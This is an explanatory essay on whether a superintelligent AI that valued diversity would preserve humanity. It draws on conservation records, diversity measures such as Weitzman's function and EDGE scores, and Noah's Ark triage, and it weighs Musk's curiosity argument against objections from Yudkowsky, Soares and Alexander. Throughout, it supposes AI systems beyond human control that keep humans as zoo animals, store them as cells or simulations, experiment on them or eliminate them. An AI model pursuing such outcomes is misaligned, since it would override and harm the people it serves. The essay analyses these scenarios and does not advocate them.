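# What the record of species protection says about humanity's prospects as a protected population

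## The hope that an AI would keep humans for the sake of variety

Conservation is the work of keeping species and their habitats from disappearing. Humans decide which animals and plants get reserves, laws, guards and breeding programmes, and the populations they protect have no say. For many species, those decisions determine whether they will still exist in a hundred years.

Some people who expect machines to overtake humans hope that a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than humans at nearly every task, would keep humanity going because it valued a varied world, roughly as humans keep gorillas. Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so nobody can test this hope directly. But people have been protecting other species on a large scale for more than a century, and their successes and failures are the largest body of evidence on how weak populations fare when a much stronger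 party decides to keep them. Here, the protector is the more powerful party, which decides whether and how to keep a weaker population, and the protected population is the group whose survival depends on those choices.

### Musk's argument from curiosity

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, gave the strongest current version of this hope in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison. He first said that he thinks AI may exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that the human share of intelligence will at some point drop below one percent. He does not expect humans to be in charge after that. If there is a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, he said, it would be foolish to assume that anyone could keep control of it. He thinks people can still try to give the AI the right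 values.

Musk proposes that an AI should value xAI's stated mission, understanding the universe. An agent with that goal has to exist and be curious, so it should want intelligence to last and spread. He thinks it should also want many kinds of intelligence, because more of a single kind leaves things out; later in the conversation he made the same point about types of consciousness. Humanity is one of those kinds, and a curious agent would also want to find out where humanity goes next, which it can't do if it has removed humanity.

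Musk also argued that an AI would gain very few extra robots or solar cells by eliminating humans, and that the robots would be copies of ones it already had. It would lose the information associated with humanity, he said, and any chance to watch humans evolve.

This is a better argument than it may look at first. It doesn't need the AI to love people or obey them. It needs the AI to be curious and humans to be cheap. Put as an inequality, the AI keeps humanity whenever

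value of what it learns from humans > value of the best other use of the same resources.

Musk compares humans with the few extra identical robots an AI could make in their place, which would add very little variety. Patel doubted this comparison, since an AI might turn the same atoms into something more interesting than humans. Musk called all of this a matter of probabilities and acknowledged that an AI might not stick to its mission.

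Musk had been making a simpler version of this case since he launched xAI. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reported a talk in which he called a "maximally curious" AI the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He was comparing humanity with the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system. The 2026 version adds the point about cost and the example of apes.

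### The chimpanzee comparison

Patel brought up chimpanzees as an objection. He pointed out that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but they are not expanding the chimpanzee's range. Musk replied that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees, and that they could exterminate them all but have chosen not to.

That reply supports much less than Musk's argument from curiosity, which concludes that humanity would grow and prosper. The chimpanzees are only a population that its protector has not wiped out. When Patel asked whether this was the best case for humans, Musk said he thinks Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilization. He named Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior machines run a society where humans live in comfort, as the nearest thing to a good future. So the chimpanzee comparison is perhaps better read as the minimum he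 expects for humans than as his prediction.

In a 2018 television interview, which Axios wrote up in *Elon Musk*, Musk used the same animals as a warning. He said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees now live in small corners of the world, he said, some in zoos and others in jungles so confined that they resemble big cages. He called this "one possible outcome for us" and offered brain implants from his company Neuralink as a way to avoid it.

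Both descriptions of the apes are fair, but they use different baselines. The apes' situation looked like a disaster in 2018, when Musk compared it with what they had before humans spread, and like restraint in 2026, when he compared it with extermination. (How wild apes have fared inside the protected zones is a separate question.) Whether the comparison is comforting depends on which baseline people would apply to themselves.

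### Pets and zoos

The idea is much older than xAI. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot, Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on what might happen if computers ran a country's economy or nuclear defences. Minsky thought such a machine might come to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Switching it off would not solve the problem, he thought, because by then the country would depend on it as it depends on food. Humans might never regain control and would survive only if the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

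Minsky gave no reason why a machine would want a pet and left the outcome to luck. Musk tries to supply a reason by appealing to curiosity. According to Darrach, Minsky also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, so the remark dates from a time when some researchers thought the issue would soon arise.

The physicist Max Tegmark called this idea the "zookeeper" scenario in his book *Life 3.0*, where it is one of twelve possible futures. In Conn's (2017) summary for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. According to a SuperSummary study guide, the zoo is comfortable, the confinement is permanent and the humans get only the bare necessities.

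Two of Tegmark's other futures are similar. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. The "protector god" works for human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their destiny. In all of these futures humans survive and an AI holds the power, but a person could reasonably want to live in one and dread another. If we knew only that an AI would keep humans, we would know very little of what matters to the people it keeps.

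An AI's interest in humans wouldn't guarantee their safety either, because it could find them fascinating and still treat them horribly. Shin recalled a 1967 short story, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer destroys humanity except for five people, whom it tortures without end. An AI could also lose interest. On Cheeky Pint, Musk speculated that our world may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it will keep paying for it only while we stay interesting, because people who run simulations stop the boring ones. He may have been half joking, but the remark is odd coming from someone whose plan for human survival depends on our being interesting.

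### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, under the question *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they give two replies to the hope that an AI would keep humans for variety. The reply they emphasize most is about the AI's desires, not about animals. They expect an AI to end up with strange and complicated desires, and they see no reason for it to share the human wish to preserve nature, which looks to them like a quirk of one species.

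That reply also applies to Musk's version, although the page is about nature conservation rather than curiosity. If developers can't reliably choose what an AI ends up wanting, they can't reliably make it want to understand the universe.

In their other reply, they grant the drive but call it "spotty" in humans. People fight for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice. Many people would gladly be rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills half a million children every year. The screwworm fly is a parasite whose larvae eat their way through living animals. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that most people, given unlimited technology, would alter it so that it caused less pain or laid its eggs in plants. Most people want to preserve the parts of nature they like and improve some of the rest.

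Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a similar drive that finds certain human states of mind abhorrent and breeds people without loneliness, or without music. The AI would consider this a kindness, like the one we might do for the screwworm's victims. They conclude that people will flourish under an AI only if it cares specifically about their flourishing.

The prediction about strange desires is a claim about how training shapes an AI, so no fact about pandas can confirm or refute it. People can check the claim about spottiness, but that requires looking at the pattern across thousands of decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares offer only a few vivid examples, which anyone could match with a few ugly species that were saved. They also set aside the fact that preservation often loses when it conflicts with other goals, allowing that this may only reflect humanity's limited technology and that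 a more advanced protector might not have to choose. That concession helps anyone defending the hope.

### What conservation can and cannot tell us

Musk, Minsky and the conservation analogy all run several things together. It helps to pull them apart:

1. Would the AI want to keep humans?
2. If it wanted to, would it succeed?
3. If it succeeded, would the humans it kept live well?

The hope comes true only if all the answers are yes, so its probability is a product:

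P(hope) = P(wants to) × P(succeeds, given that it wants to) × P(they live well, given that it succeeds)

Suppose someone puts the factors at 50%, 80% and 50%. Each figure sounds fairly hopeful, but their product is 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why even a very good argument about the AI's motives leaves most of the case unproven.

Conservation is poor evidence about an AI's motives because humans are the protectors in every case. A thousand protected species are therefore closer to one test of whether powerful minds care about weaker ones than to a thousand independent tests. Humans also have particular reasons to care about other species. They evolved among other animals, need living ecosystems for food and water, and respond to the young of other mammals with feelings that help them care for their own children. We would see the same protection whether concern for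 other species comes with intelligence in general or only with a history like ours.

The record of species protection shows that a dominant species will sometimes give something up to protect a weaker one. An AI that learned from human writing might also pick up some human concern for living things, but that would depend on its training, and the fate of the chimpanzee isn't evidence for it.

The evidence is much better on whether protection succeeds and how well the protected live. Each reserve, hunting ban or zoo shows what happened once someone wanted to protect a species. The cases also differ in funding, enforcement and how much the protector wanted the land for something else, so we can see which of these affected the outcome. Some failures may not carry over to a superintelligence, which would be less likely than a park service to lose a species through ignorance. But it could still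 fail because it cared only a little, since greater ability does not by itself make anyone care more. On quality of life, animals can provide evidence about health, confinement and control over breeding, but hardly any about the complaint that a people under a kind keeper is still not free.

### Measuring protection

Wanting a species to survive is not enough. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) reported in October 2025 that 61% of bird species have declining populations, compared with an estimated 44% in 2016, even though birds have more human admirers than most animals. The decline might have been steeper without protection, so the figure doesn't show that protecting birds fails. To judge what a protector achieved, one has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the protection (the counterfactual), which researchers estimate from similar cases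 that had none.

The Namibian's *Species’ ingenious survival strategies no match for human destruction* reported in 2026 that more than 30 species of deep-sea vent snail are not in danger, because they live in marine protected areas that are closed to mining. *Lirapex felix*, a vent snail in the Indian Ocean, is critically endangered because of mining activity there. The contrast suggests that the closures work, but the evidence would be much weaker if the closed areas held nothing that miners wanted, since the snails there would then have been safe anyway.

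The IUCN Red List is the standard measure of how close a species is to extinction. IUCN (2001) set the definitions of its most serious categories, and the plain wording for the others follows The Living Rainforest's *IUCN Conservation Status Explained*.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinct | No reasonable doubt that the last individual has died |
| Extinct in the Wild | Survives only in captivity or cultivation, or in populations well outside its past range |
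| Critically Endangered | Extremely high risk of extinction in the wild |
| Endangered | Very high risk |
| Vulnerable | High risk |
| Near Threatened | Likely to qualify as threatened in the near future |
| Least Concern | Widespread and abundant |
| Data Deficient | Too little information to judge |
| Not Evaluated | Nobody has yet assessed it |

After the first update of 2026, the IUCN Red List held 175,909 species, according to Artensterben's *Bettongia penicillata*, a German web page on extinctions. Of these, 49,505 were threatened, which means they were classed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. A species' status can also improve. Euronews's *‘Conservation works’* (2026) reported that the December 2026 update brought better news for the sei whale and the Arabian oryx.

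Those two animals recovered in different ways. The whale recovered in the sea after countries restricted whaling. This is protection in the wild, in which the protector leaves a population where it lives and limits the harm done to it. The oryx had died out in the wild by the early 1970s, and people brought it back from captive herds. Keeping a species outside its natural habitat, in zoos, seed banks or frozen cell collections, is called ex situ (Latin for "off site") conservation. The humans in Tegmark's zoo would be an ex situ population, and if no others were left, an assessor would have to list *Homo sapiens* as Extinct in the Wild.

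The IUCN Red List would leave out much that matters to a person kept for the sake of variety, because it grades a species' risk of extinction, not how well its members live. A captive herd that breeds reliably counts the same whether its animals are healthy or spend their days pacing along a fence.

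## What an agent that values diversity would choose to keep

People who say that an AI would keep humans for the sake of variety rarely say how it would measure variety. The choice of measure matters because a collector with room for ten birds could want ten that differ as much as possible, or the ten rarest, or equal numbers of each kind. Economists and conservation biologists have developed exact formulas, called diversity measures, that score a set of species, or of anything else, by how different its members are. These formulas apply to humans as they do to any other animal, and humans score lower than one might expect.

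### Weitzman's diversity function

The economist Martin Weitzman published an influential formula in 1992, in an article called "On Diversity". It starts from the distance between each pair of objects in a set. The distance from one object to a group is its distance from the nearest member, so a bird with one close cousin in the group counts as close to the group, however different the others are. Writing d for distance, the diversity V of a set S is

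V(S) = the largest value, over every member i, of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

To calculate a group's diversity, one removes a member, records its distance from its nearest relative among the rest, and repeats this until one member is left. The total is the sum of these distances plus a fixed starting value for the last member. Some orders of removal may give larger totals than others, and the group's diversity is the largest total.

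The great apes are a small example. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* reports that the human lineage split from the gorilla's about 9 million years ago and from that of chimpanzees and bonobos about 7 million years ago. Chimpanzees and bonobos split from each other about 2.5 million years ago. If the distance between two species is the time since they split, in millions of years, then chimpanzees alone count for 9, their distance from gorillas. Bonobos add 2.5 and humans add 7, for a total of 18.5. Counting the three species in any other order gives the same total.

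Adding up the branches of the family tree also gives 18.5. The three species share a branch of 2 million years after the gorilla lineage split off. The human branch then runs for 7 million years, chimpanzees and bonobos share a branch of 4.5 million, and each of those two species has its own branch of 2.5 million. Weitzman showed that his function always equals the total branch length of a tree. When a species dies out, the loss is roughly the length of the branch it shared with no other species.

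Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied the method to the world's fifteen crane species, using genetic distances. The whooping crane had fallen to sixteen wild birds in 1941, and he put its risk of extinction in the wild within fifty years at 35%, the joint highest of the fifteen. But it has four close relatives, one of them very secure. A small improvement in its chances added less than half as much expected diversity as the same improvement for the sandhill crane, the safest of the fifteen, which has no close relatives. Weitzman remarked that people who say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity are often really thinking of its beauty or majesty. He left such benefits out of the measure, though he thought a full accounting could include them.

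An object identical to one already in a set doesn't make the set more diverse, so Musk was right that a few more copies of the same robot would bring an AI no extra variety.

### The EDGE score

Conservationists at the Zoological Society of London use a related measure to pick out neglected species. Its name, EDGE, stands for Evolutionarily Distinct and Globally Endangered. Isaac, Turvey and colleagues (2007), in *Mammals on the EDGE*, measured distinctness by dividing each branch of the tree equally among the living species that descend from it. In their example, one species has a million years to itself, shares the previous million with one other species and the million before that with two others, and shares the 2 million before that with four others. Its distinctness, or ED, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 2/5 = 2.23 million years. The full score is

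EDGE = ln(1 + ED) + GE × ln 2

where GE runs from 0 for a species of Least Concern to 4 for a Critically Endangered one. The logarithms mean that each step up in danger counts as a doubling of the risk of extinction.

This treats a species the same whether its relatives are thriving or nearly gone. *The EDGE2 protocol* (Gumbs, Gray and colleagues, 2023) takes the relatives' extinction risk into account. It scores a species by multiplying its distinctness by its probability of extinction, which is set at 0.97 for Critically Endangered species and halved with each step down, to about 0.06 for Least Concern. Distinctness, now called ED2, is the length of the species' own branch plus, for each deeper branch, its length times the probability that all the other species descended from it die out. The Indian pangolin's distinctness rose because its three closest relatives are Critically Endangered.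 The distinctness of long-beaked echidnas fell somewhat because the short-beaked echidna is safe and would carry on their shared branch.

Humans would start with the 7 million years of evolution they share with no other living species. Chimpanzees and bonobos are both Endangered, with an extinction probability of 0.485 each, so the 2 million years that the three species share would add 2 × 0.485 × 0.485, or about half a million. Deeper branches would add perhaps 2 million more, because gorillas and orangutans are at even greater risk. The total is roughly 10 million years, and humans' distinctness score rises with the other apes' risk of extinction.

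As a species of Least Concern, humans would have an EDGE2 score of about 0.6 million years. The mountain pygmy possum, the highest-scoring mammal, has a score of 25 million years. If humans became Critically Endangered, their score would rise sixteenfold. A protector that set its priorities by this score would give humans little attention until they were close to extinction.

### Humans, aardvarks and tuataras

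The measures rank humans well below some animals that few people think about. Gumbs and colleagues found that the aardvark is the most distinct mammal, with an ED2 of about 77 million years. The tuatara, a reptile from New Zealand, is the last member of its order. Its lineage split from that of snakes and lizards around 250 million years ago, according to *The tuatara genome reveals ancient features of amniote evolution*. In *Global conservation status of the jawed vertebrate Tree of Life*, Gumbs, Scott and colleagues (2024) credited the tuatara with 243 million years of history that no other living species shares.

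| What disappears | Approximate loss, in millions of years |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, while bonobos remain | 2.5 |
| Humans, while chimpanzees and bonobos remain | 7 |
| Chimpanzees and bonobos, while humans remain | 9.5 |
| The aardvark | 77 |
| The tuatara | 243 |

The aardvark's figure is its ED2, which includes a little credit for deeper branches. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the human split from chimpanzees at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, so the human figure may be somewhat high. Neither detail affects the ranking. An agent that cared only about branch length would give up humanity to save the tuatara, whose branch is far longer.

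Humans aren't at the bottom of the list either. The median mammal has an ED2 of 2 million years. If the agent could keep only two of the three species in the ape example, it would always keep humans and one of the others. But if it had to choose between humans and the chimpanzee–bonobo pair, it would choose the pair.

Jawed vertebrates alone represent 782 billion years of evolutionary history, and losing humans would remove about one part in 110,000 of it. In their 2024 survey, Gumbs and colleagues expect 86 to 150 billion years of that history to disappear over the next 50 to 500 years because of human activity. Even the low figure is more than 12,000 times what humans contribute. An AI that valued the tree of life could stop the damage without killing anyone, but it would have a strong reason to restrict what people do, probably through very strict conservation laws.

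### Distance between minds, languages and cultures

An obvious objection is that years since a common ancestor are the wrong measure of diversity. Humans write symphonies and build telescopes, and a tuatara presumably has much more in common with an ordinary lizard than its family tree suggests. Weitzman used genetic distances mainly because biologists had measured them. He thought differences in behaviour would also work if someone could quantify them, and he asked critics of his distances to propose better ones.

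There is no agreed scale for the distance between a human mind and a chimpanzee's. Nehring and Puppe's *Diversity* offers a way to think about that distance without one. They list the features that matter, give each a weight, and define the diversity of a set as the total weight of the features that at least one member has, counting each feature once. In their example, whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so adding a whale to a rhinoceros increases diversity less than adding it to a shark. If living in the ocean also counts, the whale moves closer to the shark. The ranking of sets by diversity therefore depends on which features are listed.

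If the list includes written language and mathematics, humans come out far ahead of every other animal, but an AI would have both too. Since each feature counts once, humans would add nothing to the world's diversity by having them. Diversity depends on the distance to the nearest relative, and on a scale of minds ours might be the AI itself, which learned from our writing. Humans would then add only what the AI lacks. That could be a body and a childhood, though other apes have those too, or conscious experience if the AI has none. Intelligence may be where humans add least, though I expect most people would name it as what an AI would find interesting about us.

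The answer is more hopeful if languages and cultures count. If each language is a separate member of the set, humanity contributes thousands of members instead of one, and keeping those languages in use takes whole communities of speakers. A language with no known relatives would count for much more than one of two similar neighbours. But cultures borrow from each other, so their relations don't form a neat tree. Nehring and Puppe explain that the simple rule, which adds each new member's distance from the nearest existing member, then gives totals that depend on the order in which members are added. Weitzman's full formula still gives a single total, but an object can add more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it, which seems backwards.

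An agent could also value linguistic diversity without valuing the languages that people speak now. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, imagine a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible. Applied to the human population, the box might give everyone a common language and a private second language unlike any other. Linguistic diversity would be far higher than today, but nobody could speak their second language with anyone else.

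### Small numbers, welfare and frozen cells

Weitzman's formula takes a list of species and leaves out how many individuals each one has. The whooping crane counted as one species when it had sixteen wild birds, just as the abundant sandhill crane did. An AI that valued diversity in this way could therefore keep very few people, provided they could go on breeding. Other measures include population size. Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* combines the differences between species with their relative abundance. That might not help humans, because many such measures go up when species' numbers are more even. There are far more people than chimpanzees, so reducing the number of people could increase measured diversity.

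These formulas don't measure whether the members live well. If every person on Earth became miserable, humanity's branch would be as long as before. A measure based on mental states could even give unusual kinds of misery a higher score because they are unusual. Baum and Owe considered a similar case, in which three people must be in excruciating pain and the only choice is whether their pains are of the same type or different types. They tentatively preferred the same type, and said they struggled with the question.

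The measures also leave open what counts as a member. Weitzman noted that cranes can breed in captivity, so crane species were in less danger than wild cranes. He decided to count only wild birds, but his formula would have worked equally well with captive ones.

San Diego's Frozen Zoo stores living cells from rare animals in liquid nitrogen, and biologists can in principle clone an animal from them. Conservationists want such collections as a backup for living populations. A protector that cared only about genetic variety could keep the cells in place of the living animals, because the cells carry the same genes and need no habitat. It might even prefer them, since frozen cells are safe from poaching and inbreeding.

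A digital record needs even less room. Yoo and colleagues sequenced six ape species from cultured cells, recovered more than 99% of each genome and made the results freely available. If distance is measured as difference in DNA, a computer could calculate the apes' diversity from those files after the last ape had died.

Frozen cells would preserve much less of humanity than of a snail, because they hold no language, no memories and nothing that people have taught each other. An agent that measured diversity by differences between minds or cultures would therefore need to keep more than cells, though recordings or a simulation might be enough.

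### The substitution problem

Musk argues that an AI that values diversity would rather keep humans than have slightly more identical robots. That choice is easy, but it would be harder if the robots were varied. Patel suggested to him that an AI could make a million different varieties of robot and give them their own star systems while humans stayed on Earth. Humans would add to such a collection only as much as they differed from the thing in it most like them. Each new kind of mind could reduce that difference but not increase it. As the AI filled the galaxy with variety, valuing diversity would give it less and less reason to care about us.

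Still, adding humans to a collection never makes it less diverse, and an agent with resources to spare could keep the humans and also build the robots. It would have a reason to drop humans only if the resources they use would produce more variety elsewhere.

Patel worried that an AI good at designing minds might manage that. Musk's point about resources is a fairly good answer, at least where the rivals are robots. But the same point also counts against him, because some forms of humanity would take far fewer resources to keep than eight billion free people on a planet of their own.

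The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that an AI's curiosity about humans might not protect them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but this rarely goes well for the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than flourishing, let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group, or want to replace humans with intelligent lizard-people after a thousand years. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, and then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Alexander also doubted that leaving society intact was an efficient way to study it. He thought the AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps crude ones.

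Alexander also worried about what a formal definition of curiosity would reward. Humans may be more complex than moon rocks, but on some definitions random noise is more complex than humans. Diversity measures have the same weakness. A random string of DNA letters as long as the human genome would differ from it at about three positions in four, many times more than the chimpanzee's genome does. A hard drive full of random letters would therefore count as highly diverse. A better distance measure could rule this out, but someone would have to find it and get the AI to use it. Alexander called understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, and objected only to making it the whole plan for safety.

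In answer to the question *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence could learn effectively without any feeling like fascination, much as a chess program wins without dedication. Even if it did have such a drive, they argue, it could almost certainly build minds more fascinating than ours. And if it cared about its own history, it might keep human brains preserved in amber, or a file recording how our atoms were arranged.

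*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* illustrates the point with symmetry. An AI that loved symmetry would not necessarily keep humans, even though they are symmetrical, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. If only humans would do, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the clones using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs kept chickens in cramped cages, rather than giving them good lives, because the cages produced eggs for less money. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of an AI that valued truth, beauty or anything else that isn't about us.

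Diversity seems to me a partial exception. An agent that loves symmetry wants only copies of the most symmetrical thing, but an agent that loves variety gets little from a second copy of its favourite and may well want the runner-up. Humans could therefore keep a place without being the most interesting arrangement of atoms, as long as they differ enough from everything else to justify the resources they use. The point about chickens still applies in full, though, because a few humans in storage might differ from everything else just as much as a free population does.

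### Lost information and the value of originals

Musk's best answer to the idea that an AI could store a record of humanity instead of keeping humans is that it could no longer see how they would develop. A file records humanity only up to the day it was made, so the AI would have to predict what people would have done next. A prediction good enough to replace the real thing might need a simulation so detailed that the people in it would be conscious. Alexander also raised that possibility, and thought the AI wouldn't care either way.

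This reply gives the AI a reason to keep a living population, and even to leave it alone, since a zookeeper who directs every detail of the animals' lives learns little about what they would do by themselves. That is much better than keeping only frozen samples. Unfortunately, it also gives the AI a reason not to help, because curing a disease or stopping a war would spoil the observation too. The reason for observing people also gets weaker as the AI gets better at predicting them, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at that.

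Another answer is that originals matter. Baum and Owe discuss Napoleon's hat, an example from the philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen. About 25 of his hats survive, and one sold for $1.4 million. A perfect copy would be worth far less, because the hat's value comes from its history with Napoleon, not from its felt and silk. An AI that felt this way about humanity would not accept a simulation as a substitute, however accurate.

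No diversity measure gives a reason to prefer an original to a perfect copy, since the distance between them is zero. The AI would need a separate attachment to originals. That attachment would also protect our existence better than the lives we lead, much as collectors preserve Napoleon's hats but don't wear them.

### How much diversity is worth

So far the agent has cared only about variety. A real one would have other goals too, and the outcome would depend on how much weight it gave variety. Baum and Owe, who work at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to determine whether diversity is valuable in itself, and how valuable, by consulting their own intuitions about imaginary cases.

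In one case, they imagine that the universe is about to end and only a small capsule will survive, with nobody left to see it. They would rather put in a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. This preference might come from sentiment about the last relics of civilization, so they replace the objects with three invented kinds, known only to differ from one another. They still want one of each, even when a random process fills the capsule instead of a person. They conclude that diversity has some value of its own.

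An agent that values diversity seems unlikely to keep much. In one thought experiment, a genie will rearrange the entire cosmos in whatever way is morally best, which might mean repeating the same pattern of wellbeing everywhere. On one view, diversity should decide only between options that are equally good in every other respect. On another, it is worth giving up only a little wellbeing for more diversity.

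These are two people's intuitions about what is good, so they don't show what an AI would want. They are still discouraging, because Baum and Owe are sympathetic to diversity and yet did not rate it highly. Baum and Owe also discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's observation that when there are very many species, losing a few reduces diversity only a little. Sober concluded that people who mind every extinction must also care about something else, perhaps the species themselves.

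If an AI used diversity only as a tiebreaker, it would keep humans only when it could do so without sacrificing anything it wanted more. If it gave diversity a small weight, it would sacrifice a little to keep us, and our survival would depend on whether keeping us required less than that.

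## How conservation agencies choose which species to save

A protector that values variety still has to decide how much to spend on it. Conservation triage means dividing a limited budget among species by expected benefit and cost, so that some get nothing. "Triage" comes from emergency medicine, where doctors short of beds and staff may give up on a few patients who need a lot of care to treat many who need less. A few governments now use an explicit formula to divide their species budgets this way. Most conservation money is spent without a formula, and it goes to rather different animals.

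### The Noah's Ark problem

Weitzman, the economist behind the diversity function, later turned to the question of cost. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with an ark too small for every species. The size of the ark stands for the conservation budget, and boarding stands for any project that improves a species' chances, such as protecting its habitat. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) quotes his description of Noah as a practical outdoorsman who wants a simple list, so that he can stand at the door and check off one species at a time. Weitzman's list ranks each species by

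R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, which depends on how much it differs from its relatives. U is the value people place on it for other reasons, such as the cuteness of pandas or the usefulness of goats. ΔP is how much the project would raise the species' probability of survival, and C is the project's cost. R is therefore the expected value gained per unit of money spent. Noah boards the species with the highest R first, then the next highest, until the budget runs out.

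The formula includes how much a project would change a species' chance of survival (ΔP), but not how endangered the species is. ΔP is zero both for a species that will die out whatever anyone does and for one that is perfectly safe without help.

Suppose Noah has a budget of 10 and three species to consider:

| Species | D + U | ΔP | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B | 26 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.34 |
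| C | 30 | 0.3 | 6 | 1.50 |

Noah funds species A first, which takes 4 of his 10 units. The remaining 6 cover 60% of B's project, leaving nothing for C. The expected gain is about 30, with 80 × 0.2 = 16 from A and 0.6 × 26 × 0.9 ≈ 14 from B. If Noah had funded half of each project to be fair, he would also have spent 10 units, but the expected gain would have been only 24.

If B's project cost twice as much, its R would fall to 1.17, below C's. Noah would then fund A and C in full and give B nothing. B would lose its funding only because of the higher cost, since it would be as distinctive and useful as before and would benefit just as much from help.

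Even at the original prices, B is chosen only because the calculation assumes that 60% of a project does 60% of the good. If partly finished projects are useless, Noah's best choice is A and C, which together gain 25. B would use the whole budget and gain 23.4.

### Why some species get nothing

Weitzman called the best plan "extreme". It gives some species the most protection money can buy and the rest the minimum, with at most one species in between. The simplest reason is that each extra unit of money spent on a species does as much good as the last, until its project is fully funded. If moving one unit from species C to species A does more good, so does moving the next, until A's project is fully funded or C is down to the minimum.

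Weitzman's full model gives a second reason, based on what species share. Marginal Revolution describes his example of two species, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. The same money could raise either species' chance by one percentage point. Weitzman would help the safer species, though most people would probably help the other.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose each species has unique features worth 10, and the two share features worth another 10, which survive if either species does. Raising the safe species' chance of survival from 99% to 100% adds 0.1 for its unique features and 0.099 for the shared ones, because it removes the remaining risk of losing both species. Raising the other's chance from 1% to 2% also adds 0.1 for its unique features, but only 0.001 for the shared ones, because the safe species was already likely to preserve them. Helping the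 safe species therefore adds almost twice as much value. Weitzman's advice to favour the secure sandhill crane over the famous whooping crane followed a similar logic.

Both reasons depend on simplifications. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, point out that making a species safer often costs more the safer it already is, as with threatened Australian birds. The first money spent on a species then does more good than the last, so it may be better to help many species a little. Weitzman defended his assumption as a fair approximation when a project changes a species' chances of survival only slightly.

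The formula also ignores how species affect one another. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, money spent on the prey helps both, so the prey should come first even if the predator would have ranked slightly higher by itself. Courtois and colleagues added such links to the model and found that the order of boarding can change but the best plan is still extreme. Shamir (2011), in *An Interior Optimal Species Preservation Policy*, found that the best plan can be a compromise when species depend on a keystone species to survive. Courtois and colleagues think the original formula suits a zoo or gene bank better than a wild habitat, because species kept apart don't interact.

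### Ranking species in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's Department of Conservation was the first government agency to rank its threatened species in roughly this way, using a method called the Project Prioritization Protocol. The Australian state of New South Wales then adapted the method. *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes that adaptation in detail.

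The state had 917 threatened species on its list. The planners set aside those that were too poorly known, that needed no special help, that ranged too widely or that lived mostly elsewhere. That left 368, of which 312 were plants. Panels drawn from 262 experts designed a project for each one, with the aim of giving it a 95% chance of having a viable population in a hundred years. Each project's score was

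P = B × L / C

where B is the gain in the probability of viability, L is the likelihood that the project works and C is its cost over 50 years.

To find B, the experts estimated how likely the species was to be viable without a project. Their suggested starting points were 5% for a Critically Endangered species, 30% for an Endangered one and 90% for a Vulnerable one. Subtracting these from 95% gives a benefit of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.05. To find L, they estimated the chances that managers could carry out each action, that the action would reduce the threat, and that the species would respond, and then multiplied all of these. This makes L low for complicated projects. If a project needs ten actions and each has a 90% chance of success, L is only 0.35.

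Cost affected the ranking most. The cheapest project cost about $17,000 over 50 years and the most expensive more than $23 million, and cheap projects tended to rank highest. Brazill-Boast and colleagues found no significant relationship between a project's score and either its benefit or its likelihood of success. Securing the first 100 species would cost about $483,000 a year, and the first 300 about $4.9 million. The last 68 would cost almost as much as the first 300 combined. Only three animals reached the top band of 80 species, compared with the nine or ten expected if animals were spread evenly across the ranking.

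New South Wales counted every species equally, so its formula has no term like D or U. New Zealand's method lets planners give more weight to species they value more. In a trial with 32 projects, the budget covered 16 when all species counted equally but only 11 when they were weighted this way.

No government seems to follow such a list exactly, and New South Wales certainly doesn't. The experts' estimates were so uncertain that a typical project could have ranked anywhere within a range of 60 places, so the planners sorted the projects into five broad bands. They also don't stop funding a project just because its score has dropped, since stopping and restarting would waste money and lose the help of local people. Species B, which lost all its funding in the Noah's Ark example when its price doubled, would probably have kept it for a while in New South Wales.

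### The dispute over triage

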